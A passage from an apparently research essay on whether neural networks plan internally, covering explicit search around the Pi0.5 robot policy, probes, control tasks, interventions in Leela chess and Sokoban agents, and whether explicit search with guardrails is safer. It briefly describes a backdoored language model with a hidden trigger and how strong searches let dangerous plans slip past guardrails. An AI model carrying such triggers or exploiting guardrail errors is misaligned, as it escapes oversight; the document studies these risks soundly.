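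| Explicit search | Succeeds if its world model is right | Finds the detour once the world model includes the door | Improves with more candidates, until errors in the model or the score take over |

Changing the layout is meant to distinguish the two middle rows. A cached map and an internal search both handle many new goals, but only the search should respond correctly when a distant door changes. The bottom two rows have nearly the same predictions, but this matters less because an experimenter can switch off an explicit search and repeat the test.

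The budget column is the hardest to interpret, because extra denoising steps may improve a plan by smoothing it even if the route was settled at the start. Comparing improvements across conditions helps separate smoothing from search. Suppose more steps raise success by 5 percentage points in familiar mazes and by 30 after a distant door closes, with routes of equal length. The extra computation is then probably helping to find the detour. If the improvement is 5 points in both conditions, it probably isn't. A one-pass network has no budget to vary, so the experimenter can only train versions with more or fewer layers, and a deeper network may store more answers as well as compute more.

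A system that searches internally can also fail because its model of doors is bad, and it would then look like a cached map. Similarly, anyone who saw only the peg failures of the true-state planners in *AnyGoal* would have mistaken those planners for stored mappings. A failure is informative only if the system correctly predicts the effects of single moves in the changed maze. A tester can check this directly if the system has a separate world model. For a one-pass policy, the nearest equivalent is to start it right next to the closed door and ask for goals just beyond it.

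A network could pass every part of the test without comparing complete routes. It could count moves outward from the goal through the open squares, then step to the neighboring square with the lowest count. It would respond to new goals and closed doors, and it would need more rounds for longer routes. This procedure is the waypoint correction of Myers and colleagues, carried out after the query instead of before it. It is a search by the broad definition, since it compares ways of reaching each square, but inspecting the network wouldn't reveal a list of candidate routes.

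## What can an inspector see in each arrangement?

An explicit search has to store its candidates in order to compare them, so an inspector can read them. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, built such a search around Pi0.5, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs short sequences of actions. Whenever the simulated robot needs to act, their program does the following:

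1. Draw 16 action sequences from Pi0.5, using random seeds that anyone can recompute later, and keep the first five actions of each.
2. Reset the simulator to the present moment and carry out one candidate. Record whether it completed the task, how much reward it earned, and a learned score for the resulting scene. Do the same for the other 15.
3. If any candidates completed the task, choose the one among them with the highest learned score. Otherwise add the reward and the learned score, after putting both on a common scale, and choose the highest total.
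4. Reset the simulator again and carry out the chosen five actions.

Anyone who saves these numbers can see the objective, all 16 candidates, why one of them was chosen and how large the budget was. The program takes more than twenty times as long per episode as Pi0.5 alone, and the record shows how that time was spent. An inspector can also edit the objective and replay a decision. For example, setting the weight of the learned score to zero would show which choices depended on it.

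But the record doesn't show why Pi0.5 generated those 16 candidates. If they all reach for the same handle, the important choice happens in the network, before the program compares the 16 numbers. On one of three tasks, opening a drawer, the program did only two percentage points better than picking a candidate at random. Zhang, Nie and colleagues note that selection helps only when the candidates lead to different outcomes.

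The learned score is also easier to read than to interpret. It doesn't reliably favor the task that the user asked for, even though one would expect it to measure progress on that task. The researchers found this by changing the instruction and keeping the picture the same, and nobody could have learned it from reading the program. In one version, the original instruction scored higher in only 53.7% of pairs, and in two others it scored slightly lower on average.

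### Drafts and activations

A guided denoiser leaves less to inspect. Its record contains a series of drafts, with the guide's score and gradient for each, but no rejected plans, because the sampler works on only one plan. An inspector can still measure the guide's influence by rerunning the sampler with the same noise and the guide switched off, then comparing the two plans.

Without a guide, an inspector also has no outside score to read. Previews show the plan taking shape between runs of the denoiser, but not the computation within each run. Pi0.5 on its own is an example of this arrangement, since its last stage makes actions by removing noise. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked inside its runs by passing the activations after each layer directly to the part of the network that normally turns the last layer's activations into actions. This gives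 a rough action for every layer, though Jiang and colleagues caution that these actions are diagnostics, not predictions of what the robot will do.

The same method works on a one-pass policy, which produces no drafts. Without it, an inspector has only the policy's behavior and many unlabeled activations.

| Arrangement | Open to view | Easy to edit | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search around a denoiser | Objective, candidates, scores, budget | Objective and budget | Reasons for the proposals; meaning of any learned score |
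| Guided denoiser | Drafts, guide's scores and gradients | Guide and its weight | Reasons for each draft; meaning of a learned guide |
| Conditional denoiser, no guide | Drafts and previews | Condition and number of steps | All scoring, if there is any |
| One-pass policy | Finished plan | Query | Everything between query and plan |

Activations are available in all four arrangements, but someone has to work out what they mean.

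### What success proves when a search is helping

Success on a hard new problem is some evidence that a network contains a planner. It is weaker evidence if a search program helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of an internal planner. A network with a planner would solve a certain maze with probability 0.9, and a network without one would solve it with probability 0.3. If the network solves the maze, Bayes' rule gives:

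P(planner | success) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Now add an outside search that raises the 0.3 to 0.8 and leaves the 0.9 unchanged:

P(planner | success) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

The inspector has learned almost nothing, because the system would probably have succeeded anyway. Repeating the test doesn't help much. If results in different mazes are independent, five successes in a row raise the estimate to only 31% with the outside search, compared with 98% without it. A failure is also less informative with the search, lowering the estimate to 11% rather than 3%.

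The starting figure of 20% may also have to change, but the direction is unclear. Hubinger and colleagues expect a hard-coded search to reduce the benefit of an internal one. But the chess network Leela looks ahead internally even though it normally runs inside a tree search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela's developers trained it to predict how often that search would visit each move, which may be easier if the network does a short search of its own.

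Switching off the outside search restores the stronger test, provided the network can work without it.

### Reading a plan from activations

Behavioral tests can narrow the possibilities. For example, a stored mapping should make errors that reflect the mixture of training queries, and a planner should respond correctly to a distant closed door. But to show that a network searches, an inspector would need to find a plan in its activations and show that changing the plan changes the behavior accordingly. They would also need to find alternatives that the network represented and rejected, and the score used to choose between them.

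Finding a plan is the easiest of these, but it proves the least. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues show how much a model's behavior can differ from the information it contains. In simulated scenes with six objects each, a robot had learned to pick up one particular object, such as the tomato sauce. The researchers then changed the instruction to name another visible object within reach, such as the barbecue sauce. The table shows which object the robot went for.

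| Policy | Requested object | Old object |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Pi0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Linear probes of Pi0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the requested object almost perfectly. This is not very surprising, because the probes read the activations at the words of the instruction, which include the object's name. But an inspector who used the probes to predict which object the robot would act on would have been wrong in most trials.

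The policies still used language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, Pi0.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Pi0.5 seems to need a plausible instruction but to choose the object mainly from the scene. Robot datasets often pair a scene with a single task, so a policy can learn this shortcut without making mistakes in training.

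Zhang, Nie and colleagues found something similar for success. Pi0.5 learned only to imitate actions, yet a linear probe of its activations could predict which scenes would lead to success. On tasks not used to train the probe, it explained 55% of the variation in their success measure. But the same kind of probe explained 51% when applied to DINOv2 or CLIP, two general-purpose image networks that don't control anything. A good description of the picture is enough to show that a plate is close to its target and success is likely, so the probe may have found a fact about the scene rather than an estimate of success that the policy computes.

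The search described above, which used the score, succeeded at pushing a plate 44.3% of the time, compared with 33.7% for random choice among the candidates. The program also tried out every candidate in a simulator, so this comparison doesn't show how much the score contributed. Even if the score accounted for the whole gain, the result would show only that an outside program can use the information, and Pi0.5 itself might not use it.

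*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that information about a later event may be in a language model's activations because it helps to predict the current word. Its presence doesn't mean that the model is working towards that event.

### What control tasks add

A probe is a trained model, and a powerful one may learn to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, recommends checking for this with a control task. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is called the probe's selectivity.

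For example, a large probe might predict with 90% accuracy whether a network will turn left or right at a junction, while a linear probe manages 80%. The experimenter then assigns each junction a fixed random direction and retrains both probes to predict it. If the large probe now scores 85%, it can evidently memorize junctions, and its selectivity is only 5 points. If the linear probe scores 52%, its selectivity is 28 points, so its lower accuracy on the original task is much better evidence that the network encodes the turn.

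Zhang, Nie and colleagues compared pairs of scenes from the same task and the same moment, so a probe could not score well just by recognizing the task or the time. Averaged over ten versions, their probe picked the more successful scene in 92% of pairs. They also report that accuracy fell to about 50% with shuffled labels, but they shuffled after training the probe, by randomly swapping which scene in each pair counted as the better one. Any probe would score about 50% on that test. Zhang, Leng and colleagues used a more informative control in the driving study described earlier. They trained their probes again on shuffled labels, and the probes then chose worse trajectories than random selection did.

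A control task can also fail to detect that the probe, rather than the network, is doing the planning. If the activations contain a map of the maze, a large enough probe could solve the maze itself, but it would do badly on random labels because there is no solution to compute. Its selectivity would then be high even though the network had no plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reduces this risk by making the probe predict every step of the plan at once, since a probe that predicted one step at a time could use its earlier predictions to work out the later ones. Another useful check is to compare the probe with one that is given only the maze, as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban.

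None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe found, but that may not matter if an inspector only wants a warning. Barez and colleagues describe a language model trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. A simple linear probe detected the triggered state almost perfectly. Detecting it this way didn't require explaining how the model produced the bad behavior.

### When a probe finds nothing

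A failed probe is weak evidence that a plan is absent. Suppose a network stores its next turn in two activations, each either +1 or −1. It turns left if they are equal and right if they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, neither activation alone is correlated with the turn, so a linear probe trained by least squares does no better than chance. A probe that multiplies the two activations predicts the turn correctly every time.

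A probe can miss a plan because the experimenter looked in the wrong layer or used too few examples, or because the network represents the plan in a form nobody thought to look for, such as a list of places to avoid. A nonlinear probe can find plans that a linear one misses, but a positive result from it is harder to interpret.

### Changing the plan

The next step is to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, removes the direction w that a probe uses from the activations h:

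h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If h = (3, 4) and the probe reads only the first number, then w = (1, 0), and removing that direction leaves h′ = (0, 4). The probe can no longer detect the information, and the experimenter checks whether the behavior gets worse. If it does, the network probably used what was removed, unless the edit also damaged something else. If it doesn't, the network may have another copy of the information.

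Replacing a plan is more convincing evidence than erasing it, because the experimenter can predict the new behavior. Damage to a network can easily make it fail, but will rarely make it take one particular other route. This is why it matters that researchers could send the Sokoban agent down a route they chose.

Hanna and Ameisen studied language models that sometimes wrongly wrote "a" before a word like "accountant". When they multiplied the activity of the features representing the planned word by five, the correct "an" became much more likely. Doing the same to randomly chosen features, as a baseline, didn't help. The effect was much weaker when they held the network's other features fixed, so the planned-word features seem to influence the choice of article partly through intermediate steps.

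Intervening on one component at a time can also miss effects that appear only when several are changed together. In Gemma-3-27B, the one model that relied on a rhyme stored at the line break, Ma and Rui replaced the output of one attention head at a time and found no measurable effect. Replacing five heads together switched the rhyme in 46% of samples.

Probes and interventions sometimes disagree for this sort of reason. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* found that probes could read information about the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, but swapping activations gave no clear evidence that the network used it. The network may not use the information, or it may use it indirectly, in a way that changing one square at a time doesn't disturb.

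### Rejected alternatives and the score that decided

A network that uses a plan may never have considered another, and evidence of alternatives is rarer than evidence of use. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) discusses a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The words "rabbit" and "habit" were both active in the model before it began the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" led to a different line. So the model had more than one candidate, but this doesn't show how it chose between them, since the more familiar word might simply have been more active.

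The chess experiments by Sandmann and colleagues come closer, because they found good moves that the network ranked first and then ranked lower. They took the activations after each of Leela's 15 layers, skipped the remaining layers and read off which move the network would have played. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The same selection rules gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

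Jenner and colleagues' experiments gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Information about the player's next move was present, and disturbing it made the winning first move even less likely. Apparently the look-ahead was working, but something else in the network outweighed it. This makes it less likely that the network found the right move only by luck, although its fifteen layers give it many chances to do so.

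The network has a second output, which estimates who is winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was more favorable after the winning move than after the move the network chose, so it can't have determined the choice. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible, since 87.3% of the winning moves began lines with a sacrifice and the network mostly played a quiet move instead. When they shifted the activations away from that preference, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

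This is good causal evidence about what determined the network's choice of move. The preference seems to depend on the kind of move rather than where it leads, so the process looks more like a habit overriding a calculation than a search comparing two lines by their results. An inspector who had found only the look-ahead would have expected the network to win these games. The competition between routes in the Sokoban network is still the clearer example of choosing by score.

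### Is an explicit search safer?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that it is. Lecture slides by LeCun (2023) describe a system that predicts the results of its actions with a world model and searches for the actions with the lowest cost. Some of the costs are guardrails, which the system applies to every predicted state. LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are "controllable & safe" by design instead of by fine-tuning. In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted this with language models, whose safety he attributed to fine-tuning.

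*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* agrees that explicit planning would make such a system much easier to interpret, if people can understand the hidden states of its world model. Hubinger and colleagues see another advantage in separating the objective from the search. Developers can train the objective directly to predict the true reward, so training penalizes a bad prediction even when it produces good behavior. But they add that training doesn't determine what this objective will predict in unfamiliar situations.

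The evidence for this view is that the records exist and edits work. Users can add a new obstacle to a planner's objective without retraining and can see what an objective leaves out. When Zhang, Leng and colleagues used a probe to select trajectories for Alpamayo, collisions rose slightly. The rise may be chance, but the probe's target was distance from a recorded path, which doesn't measure collisions. Anyone who reads the target's definition can see that omission and correct it.

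The opposing view is that strong optimizers exploit errors in learned scores, as they did in the experiments on images and simulated robots described earlier. A guardrail helps, but dangerous plans get past it more often as the search considers more candidates. Suppose one candidate plan in a hundred is dangerous but scores highly, and a guardrail catches 99% of such plans. With a single candidate, a dangerous plan gets through once in 10,000 decisions. With 1,000 candidates and the same guardrail, at least one gets through in about 9.5% of decisions, assuming the guardrail's misses are independent, and the search will favor it because it scores highly.

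A search program may also lead an inspector to overlook the learned parts. Leela's tree search visits moves more often when the network favors them. If the network gives a sacrifice a low starting probability because it favors safe play, a short search may hardly examine that move. The log would then show few visits to the sacrifice, but not that the network had already found and rejected it.

With enough computation, Leela's explicit search can correct the network's mistake in the forgotten puzzles. According to Sandmann and colleagues, a full search would put almost all of its visits on the winning move. This works because the search uses the exact rules of chess. A robot's planner usually has to rely on a learned world model, which may be wrong in the same situations as the network that proposes the plans.

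There is less evidence that a search can conceal a planner than that it exploits a bad score. Leela shows that a network used with an explicit search can also look ahead internally. It does not show that the outside search made this look-ahead more likely, or that the look-ahead pursued a goal of its own. A direct test would be to train two copies of a network, one with an outside search and one without, and then run the same interventions on both.
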